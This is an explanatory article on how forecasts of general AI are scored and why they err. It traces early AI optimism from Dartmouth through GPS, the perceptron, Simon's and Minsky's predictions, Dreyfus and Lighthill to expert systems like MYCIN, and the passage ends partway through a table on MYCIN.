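# Belief in shortcuts to general AI and the accuracy of AI timeline forecasts

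## What a shortcut is and how forecasts are scored

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. It has been an aim of AI research since the field began at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and researchers have been trying to predict when it will arrive for almost as long. Such a forecast, called a timeline, may be a single year or a set of probabilities spread over many years. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, published early timelines whose dates passed without general AI arriving. Many recent forecasts of AI progress have instead been too late, with systems reaching particular achievements years before forecasters expected.

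Many of the early dates rest on a belief in a shortcut, a single idea, method or resource that its supporters expect to replace most of the work left before general AI. Such a belief combines a claim about what intelligence mainly needs, a research agenda built on that claim, and a date. Suppose the head of a laboratory believes that intelligence mostly requires knowing enough facts. She has her staff type facts into a database and tells her funders that the machine will match an educated adult in ten years. Each part can fail without the others. The database may prove useful for something else even if her claim is wrong, or the claim may be right and the date wrong by thirty years.

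The date is the easiest part of these beliefs to check, which is why much of the evidence about them concerns forecasts. But a missed date does not show that the shortcut claim was false, and if general AI arrived on time by some other route, that would not support the claim.

### Scoring a forecast

Optimism bias, which is easy to confuse with overconfidence, is a systematic tendency to expect success sooner than it comes. Suppose a forecaster names the year by which she thinks each of 20 milestones (specified achievements whose arrival anyone can check) has a 50% chance of arriving. If she is not biased in either direction, about 10 should arrive by the year she named. If only 4 do, she expects milestones too soon.

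Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too extreme or ranges that are too narrow, whether the errors run early or late. Suppose a colleague gives a range of years for each of the same 20 milestones and says he is 90% sure of each range. About 18 milestones should arrive within their ranges. If only 10 do, with 5 arriving earlier and 5 later, he is badly overconfident but shows no optimism bias.

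Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters were early to test themselves this way. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained in 7% of cases when the forecast was below 20%, a fair match, but in only half of cases when the forecast was 80% or more.

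The same paper introduced the score that now carries Brier's name. For a yes-or-no question the modern version is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.) Here are four invented forecasts about what an AI system will do by the end of next year:

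| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a named medical licensing exam | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Beat the world champion at a named board game | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Win a named prize for fiction | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Assemble a wardrobe in an unfamiliar home | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

Her average score is 0.195. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25, so she has shown a little skill. The wardrobe forecast accounts for more than four-fifths of her total, and if she had said 60% for it, her average would have been 0.125. If she had rounded all four forecasts to certainty, she would have had three scores of 0 and one of 1, for an average of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

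Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's score in the long run. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

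Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or if each score is measured against a baseline. Brier calculated a score of 0.19 on his doubled scale for one set of ten rain forecasts. He compared it with the 0.42 that someone would get by knowing only that it would rain on three days in ten and saying 30% each time. Without such a comparison, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) noted that people who forecast sports or weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their fields have plentiful data.

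### When a forecast cannot be scored

If a researcher gives general AI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year and it doesn't arrive, that miss alone does not show bad calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten of their 90% forecasts. Missing three out of three on unrelated questions would be much stronger evidence of bad calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would do so only one time in a thousand. For a forecast of 100%, a single miss is enough to show bad calibration. A single outcome can still shift trust between forecasters who disagreed beforehand. If a rival had given general AI a 30% chance of arriving by the same year, the miss had a 70% probability on the rival's view, seven times the 10% on the researcher's.

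General AI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can build a track record of forecasting it. Forecasters may have records on other questions, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee it on long and fuzzy ones. The best substitute is probably a record of forecasting milestones on the way to general AI, though the errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who misjudges how fast computers will improve may miss twenty milestones in the same direction, which amounts to little more than one mistake.

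People can score a forecast only if they agree on what happened. Muehlhauser found a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 2000, so the forecast could be judged true or false depending on the reader's definition. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to score, since anyone can look up the measurement. Muehlhauser also found that long-range forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration is hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that person was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly calibrated if they gave each one 90%.

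Forecasts of general AI are vague in the same way. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. One requires the system to do most economically valuable work at human level. Another requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a third requires economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The forecast date depends heavily on the definition. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be automated by 2116.

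Forecasters can also interpret the same question differently. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, describes two AI researchers who were interviewed about human-level AI. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, while Nils Nilsson meant machines that could do around 80% of human jobs. People also mean different things by "predict", since some name the year when the event becomes more likely than not and others the year when it is almost certain. Nobody can score "human-level AI by 2030" until the forecaster specifies both the kind of AI and the level of probability. The definition at the start of this section has the same problem, because "nearly all the intellectual work" can't be scored without a list of tasks and a pass mark.

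### Why capable people expect too much

A researcher who puts a date on her own approach is partly predicting how long her own project will take. People do this badly. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name planning fallacy to the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it by asking 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, in the final semester of their honours theses, for an accurate prediction of when they would hand them in. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

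The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% of the students finished by their own best estimate. A worst-case date allows for everything going wrong, so almost all of the students should have met theirs. Only 48.7% did, so they were overconfident as well as optimistic. If anything, the averages understate the delay, because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters after the survey.

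The predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77. A supervisor who multiplied every estimate by about 1.6 would have been right on average. In a separate experiment, Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the prediction, and the optimism disappeared. In another, they asked observers to predict someone else's finishing time, and the observers' guesses were too late. A sceptic who watches a project from outside may therefore be biased in the opposite direction.

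Thirty-seven students at one university are a small sample, but *Backward planning*, a later paper on predictions of completion time, cites studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks. None of these studies can provide a correction factor for general AI forecasts, because a thesis is a familiar kind of task, while nobody has a list of past general AI projects with their finishing dates.

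*Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman fell for the planning fallacy himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average, yet his written estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The team carried on, but the book took eight years and was never used.

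Kahneman and Tversky called the team's way of thinking the inside view, which starts from the plan and the details of the case. The outside view treats the case as one of a class and starts from how the class turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance "surely a fluke" and argues for the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

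Choosing the reference class is the hard part, as Kahneman (2007) acknowledged in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*. The choice was obvious for a textbook, but two people using the outside view can reach different dates for general AI. A person who takes past predictions of general AI as the class sees a series of failures and moves the date later, while a person who takes recent AI milestones sees many that came ahead of forecast and moves it earlier.

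Another error, the winner's curse, can occur without wishful thinking. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, and Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several firms bid for drilling rights on the same land. Their estimates of the amount of oil are right on average but vary widely. The firm with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated. Thaler also reports an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their average guess at the value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01.

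This can happen without an auction. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who ranks options by noisy estimates and picks the top one should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) contains a short proof, which compares the option that looks best with the option that is best. The one that looks best has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of the truly best option averages zero, so the overestimate of the option that looks best averages zero or more.

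The effect grows with the number of options. With three equally good options, the one that looks best is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With ten, the average is 1.54. For example, if ten approaches to general AI would each need 40 years, and experts estimate each with an error whose standard deviation is 10 years, the most promising one will look, on average, as though it needs about 25 years.

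The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the favourite is overrated by 0.54 and is truly the best 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. A real shortcut, far better than its rivals, would therefore be overrated only slightly.

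Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true differences between approaches are about as large as the errors in judging them, and the prior average is 40 years, the 25-year estimate should become about 32. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, and there is no good answer for a technology that nobody has built.

Readers also get a distorted picture of what researchers expect, because they see only the dates that people chose to publish. Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers expect general AI within ten years. If half of those 10 publish their dates, but only 5% of the other 90 do, there will be 5 early dates and an average of 4.5 later ones. Early dates then make up 53% of published predictions, although only 10% of the researchers hold that view. This can happen even if nobody lies or reasons badly. AI Impacts suspects that people who are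 hopeful about AI are also more likely to become AI researchers, and guesses that this selection effect is larger than the one from publication.

These are reasons to discount a confident claim about a shortcut, but they don't come close to refuting it. People who make real breakthroughs tend to be confident too, because few people spend ten years on an idea they expect to fail. Theorists proposed the particle now called the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists trusted the idea enough to spend decades searching for it and build a huge collider before they found it in 2012. AI Impacts counts the particle among the things experts have predicted correctly. Suppose 100 people each pursue a different idea and 2 of the ideas are sound. The 2 people with sound ideas are confident, and so are 48 of the other 98. A confident person then has a 4% chance of being right, which is low but twice the chance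 of a person picked at random from the 100. Anyone who dismissed all 50 because they were confident would have dismissed both sound ideas.

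## 1956–1973: search programs and the first dated predictions

The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gave artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues planned for ten people to study it for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that used language, formed abstractions, improved themselves and solved problems then reserved for humans. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a single summer.

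That claim is weaker than the popular story, in which ten men hoped to solve AI before the autumn, and it is too vague to score. Later in the proposal, the organisers made a bolder claim, that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers' capacity, rather than the capacity itself. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four organisers, had designed the IBM 701, whose memory held 73,728 bits, or about 9 kilobytes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that anyone who thought such machines sufficient was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

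They still consider the organisers' optimism reasonable for its time. The organisers had a record of taking a complicated problem, building a simple model of it and improving the model until it worked. Computers already did calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody yet knew that parsing an English sentence was harder.

### How the first search programs worked

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had the Logic Theorist running in 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. To prove a theorem B, it worked backwards, looking for a known result of the form "if A then B" and then trying to prove A. It used rules of thumb, which the three called heuristics, to choose which attempts were worth making. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic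 Theorist and its children*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, one of them more elegantly than Whitehead and Russell had.

Simon wanted to show that a computer could solve a complex, non-numerical problem by searching the way people do, and the choice of logic was incidental. He later explained that he chose *Principia* largely because a copy happened to be on his bookshelf (quoted in History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*).

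The next program dropped the tie to logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they built to imitate students who had talked aloud while solving logic problems. GPS treats a problem as a starting object, a target object and a set of operators that change one object into another. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. Its main method, means-ends analysis, goes as follows:

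1. Compare the current object with the target and find the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator that affects that kind of difference.
3. If the operator can't be applied yet, make it a new goal to bring the object into a suitable form.
4. Apply the operator and compare again.

In one short logic problem from the paper, with everyday sentences replacing the symbols, GPS must turn "The shop is open, and if Ann is out then Bob is in" into "Bob or Ann is in, and the shop is open".

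| Current statement | Difference from the target | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is open, and if Ann is out then Bob is in | "The shop is open" comes first, not last | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| If Ann is out then Bob is in, and the shop is open | The first part has "if" where the target has "or" | Change "if X then Y" to "not X, or Y" |
| Ann or Bob is in, and the shop is open | Ann comes before Bob | Swap the two sides of "or" |
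| Bob or Ann is in, and the shop is open | None | Stop |

In the second row, GPS first tried a different operator that works only on statements containing "or". To use it, GPS would have had to turn the "if" into an "or", which was the difficulty it was trying to remove, so it dropped the attempt. GPS had twelve operators, so a blind search three steps deep would have to try 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 sequences, even if each operator could apply in only one way.

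GPS also used the same method to prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, with 33 goals and subgoals. It looked like the core of thought because Newell and colleagues had separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter, so a new subject seemed to need only a new list of objects and operators. They illustrated means-ends analysis with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but his car needs a battery, a garage has batteries, and he can reach the garage by telephone. They saw "some hope" that GPS could manage everyday common-sense thinking.

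But people had to supply the list. For logic, Newell and colleagues wrote down twelve operators, a handful of differences ranked by importance, and a table that matched operators to differences. A program for the nursery-school problem would need the fact that garages stock batteries, and a similar fact for everything else that could go wrong. The more work it takes to write such lists, the smaller GPS's share of the work of building general AI. The paper concedes that, beyond a point, the program would have to spend most of its effort discovering special methods for each subject.

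Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed a rival shortcut in the late 1950s. His perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and answered "yes" if the total passed a threshold. It had no list of facts or rules, and learned by adjusting the weights after each wrong answer. If any set of weights could give the right answer for every example, this procedure was certain to find one. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

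Some simple tasks have no such weights. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs must output "yes" when exactly one input is on and "no" otherwise. The threshold can't be below zero, because the output must be "no" when both inputs are off. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone must produce a "yes". The sum of the two weights then exceeds the threshold too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book of such results in 1969. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but nobody at the time had a good way to train them.

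### The predictions and how they turned out

On 14 November 1957, Simon made four predictions, each for "within ten years", in a talk at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

| Prediction | By November 1967 | Afterwards |
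|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Missed. The best program played respectable tournament chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, though people had posed it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Probably missed, but the wording names no critics and no test | Depends on the critic |
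| Most psychological theories will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | Missed | Programs became a common tool, but most theories are still in words |

Conversable Economist's copy of the fourth prediction stops at "qualitative statements", but the full sentence refers to qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs. The shortened version could hardly fail, since psychologists were already making plenty of qualitative statements.

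None of the four predictions is about general AI itself. Simon came closest in his next remarks, when he said that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date more specific than "a visible future".

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the talk within months. His letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), offers forecasters a Principle of Optimism, "Never make negative predictions." Forty years later, Simon still defended the predictions. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about the direction of progress, because computers did go on to beat the chess champion and prove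 new theorems. But the dates were wrong. Chess took 40 years instead of 10, so anyone who had planned a budget or a career around the talk would have been badly misled.

Simon's most famous prediction was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. It comes from a 1960 essay, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. The deadline was 1980, or 1985 if counted from the reprint, and machines could not do this by either date. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts, argues that the line sounds more extreme alone than in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

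This context softens the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage concerns who is relatively better at a job. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, and people could likewise keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon introduced the twenty-year claim with the word "technologically" and the claim about jobs with "economically". The first claim is a forecast of something broader than general AI, since "any work" includes manual work. The jobs claim has proved much more accurate. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's account of how people and machines would divide work held up remarkably well. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem solving, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground.

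In his textbook *Computation*, Minsky wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967). If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this prediction came due between 1992 and 1997, and it was wrong. He was far more cautious in the preface, where he wrote that nobody could yet set out systematically what computers can and can't do, because the methods were developing too fast and the tools for analysing them did not exist.

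The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions are less famous, but he made more of them and included margins of error. Muehlhauser collected them. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2004 without such a machine. The definitions differ, but his central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

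The much-quoted prediction that Darrach (1970) attributed to Minsky in *Life* magazine should not be counted. *Shaky, the first electronic person* quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context and that the team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, so it remains uncertain what Minsky expected in 1970.

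### Why early success did not extend

A search with b choices at each of d steps has b^d possible paths. A chess player has about 30 legal moves per turn. The table compares a search of every move with one in which a heuristic keeps only the five most plausible. The computer is assumed to examine a million paths a second, which is generous for the 1960s.

| Moves ahead, counting both players' | All 30 moves | Time | Best 5 moves | Time |
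|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 8 days | 390,625 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years | 9.8 million | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁶ years | 95 trillion | 3 years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster would let the full search look only two moves further ahead. A good heuristic helps far more, but it lowers b and leaves d in the exponent, so the explosion still occurs on longer problems. The heuristic also causes mistakes whenever the best move is not among the five.

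The Dartmouth proposal already described trying every possible answer as inefficient, and Newell and colleagues called problem solving a battle between selection techniques and an exponentially growing space of possibilities. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) could remove a problem's details, solve the simplified version and use that solution as a plan for the original. With 5 choices at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion paths. If a plan splits the problem into four parts of 5 steps each, there are only 4 × 5⁵ = 12,500 paths to search.

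Planning reduces the search only if the plan works. In the paper's example, the first plan failed when GPS tried to fill in the details, and the second succeeded. One failed plan matters little when the problem is short and a person has chosen which details to leave out. On an ordinary problem, such as arranging a house move, somebody has to know which details don't matter. The pioneers had shown that heuristics they picked themselves could overcome the combinatorial explosion on small problems, but not that those heuristics, or ones a machine came up with, would still work on larger problems.

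### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who had worked on machine translation, described the error of reasoning from such results. He argued that people who see a machine start to do something it could not do before assume that most of the work is done, although the step from doing it a little to doing it well is far larger than the first. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up the idea, which became known as the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

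Dreyfus began his attack in 1965 with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had worked on GPS. Across the field, he saw the same pattern of early success followed by grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that people use context to understand ambiguous language and unconscious processes to recognise objects, and that programs following explicit rules did neither. Armstrong and colleagues call these points astoundingly prescient for 1965, but add that readers at the time had little reason to trust Dreyfus, because he had no background in computing and was contradicting people who did.

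Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied with open contempt. His best-known point is about chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat one. Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by MIT's Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near, and Papert asked how anyone could now say where it was.

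Papert also found an arithmetic error in Dreyfus's explanation of why computers played draughts well and chess badly. Dreyfus wrote that in draughts a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With about seven legal moves per turn, a program would have to explore 7²⁰, or 8 × 10¹⁶, paths, which would take 2,500 years at a million paths a second. Dreyfus had treated a difference of degree between the two games as a difference in kind.

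Papert's more serious objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the failures of small programs on 1950s machines, without considering what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also argued that a lack of visible progress did not prove stagnation. Early aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later engineers improved aviation by working on metals or mathematics. A critic who judged the Wright brothers' twelve-second flight at Kitty Hawk by its duration would have missed its importance.

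The aviation example shows the limit of the first-step argument. A feeble first step alone proves nothing, because every technology that succeeded also had one. It matters whether the remaining work is more of the same, and one way to find out is to measure how much more computation is needed as the problem gets larger. The search programs did poorly on that test. Papert did not answer it with a timetable, and his own view of intelligence implied a long wait. He thought intelligence came from a large body of knowledge and operations on that knowledge. Even a mildly intelligent robot, he thought, might need a hundred person-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits.

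Dreyfus was therefore right that the optimism of 1965 would fade and largely right about why, but he mistakenly treated a list of unsolved problems as a permanent barrier. He concluded that no work with digital computers could directly advance the building of intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would need another kind of machine. Armstrong and colleagues observe that by 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and produce a usable translation of most texts. Dreyfus also failed to foresee that researchers would invent new methods for the problems he described.

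They find it troubling that the Dartmouth organisers looked far more reliable than Dreyfus but turned out to be far less so. This doesn't show that outsiders are generally reliable, because Dreyfus's example reflects a selection effect. Critics have made many confident claims about what machines would never do, and he is famous partly because many of his proved correct.

### What less famous researchers expected

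Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a survey in 1973 that gives some idea of opinion beyond the founders. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They said when they expected "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", and Muehlhauser reports their answers:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
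|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The median answer fell somewhere between 1992 and 2022. Nearly three-quarters of the group expected to wait longer than Simon's twenty years, and more people chose the longest option than any other. The 27% were certainly too early. The next 32% were also too early on most definitions, because few people would say that a machine had reached the adult human level by 2022. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so their calibration is unknown.

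The survey shows that the field in 1972 was more cautious than its famous members had been, but not whether this was already so in 1957 or 1967, because by 1972 several of the early dates had passed and some respondents had presumably learned from them. The only evidence for the earlier years is scattered remarks. Muehlhauser cites the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that people and computers would work in partnership for perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500 before machines could think alone. By contrast, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

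Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate how extreme it was. He is clearly right about the *Life* quotation, but the predictions of 1957 and 1967 were as confident in the original texts as their reputation suggests. He guesses that Dreyfus would have persuaded him to doubt the predictions at the time, but says he can't be confident of that.

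### The Lighthill report and the loss of funding

In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He found the results disappointing and identified the combinatorial explosion as a general cause, since methods that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

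American funding for AI also fell around 1973, and some histories treat the two events together as the first "AI winter". The American cuts had separate causes, several of which predated the Lighthill report. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. Funding for neural network research disappeared after Minsky and Papert's book of 1969. The Mansfield Amendment then required the Pentagon's research agency, a major source of AI money, to favour projects with a military purpose over basic research. A missed date for general AI didn't directly cause these cuts, because the translation committee was judging a product that its funders wanted to use.

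Accounts differ on whether AI research went through a winter in the 1970s. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson accepts that Lighthill and the Mansfield Amendment hurt basic research, but says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up, and he calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he arrived as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because the methods behind the simple demonstrations did not seem to work on anything larger. Nilsson writes that during the same decade researchers turned from general problem solvers to programs with expert knowledge of a single subject.

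## 1974–1993: knowledge bases and national programmes

The researchers who turned to single subjects in the 1970s had a new explanation for the earlier failures, which was that programs could already search well enough but mostly lacked knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University drew this lesson from DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives its figures for one compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen atom. Geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge cut them to 1.07 million. Adding chemists' rules of thumb for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single structure. A blind search would have needed a computer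 43 million times as fast to match this gain.

They concluded from such cases that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about that task, and they called this the Knowledge Principle. They also proposed a much bolder hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is", that intelligent behaviour needs no reasoning methods beyond those researchers had already found. If that was right, most of the work left before general AI was writing down knowledge.

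### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

An expert system is a program that holds specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and applies them with a simple, general procedure. Edward Shortliffe built one of the best known, MYCIN, at Stanford in the early 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. Here are three of its rules in simplified wording:

- If the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, it is *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.6).
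- If the infection began in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism probably entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (certainty 0.7).
- If the organism is *Bacteroides*, choose from clindamycin, chloramphenicol and a few other drugs.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions named one and checked their conditions. If another rule could settle a condition, MYCIN tried that rule first, and otherwise it prompted the doctor for the answer.

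When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the gap between the first rule's value and 1. The two *Bacteroides* rules together give 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88. A doctor could also qualify an uncertain answer, as the instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* explain. If she was 0.5 sure that the organism was rod-shaped, the first rule contributed 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the total fell to 0.79. These numbers behave somewhat like probabilities, but they came from experts' judgment, not from calculations using patient records.

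*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes an unusually good test of the program. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis chose ten difficult cases of the disease. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs for each case from the same written summaries, and the patient's actual treatment served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

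| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

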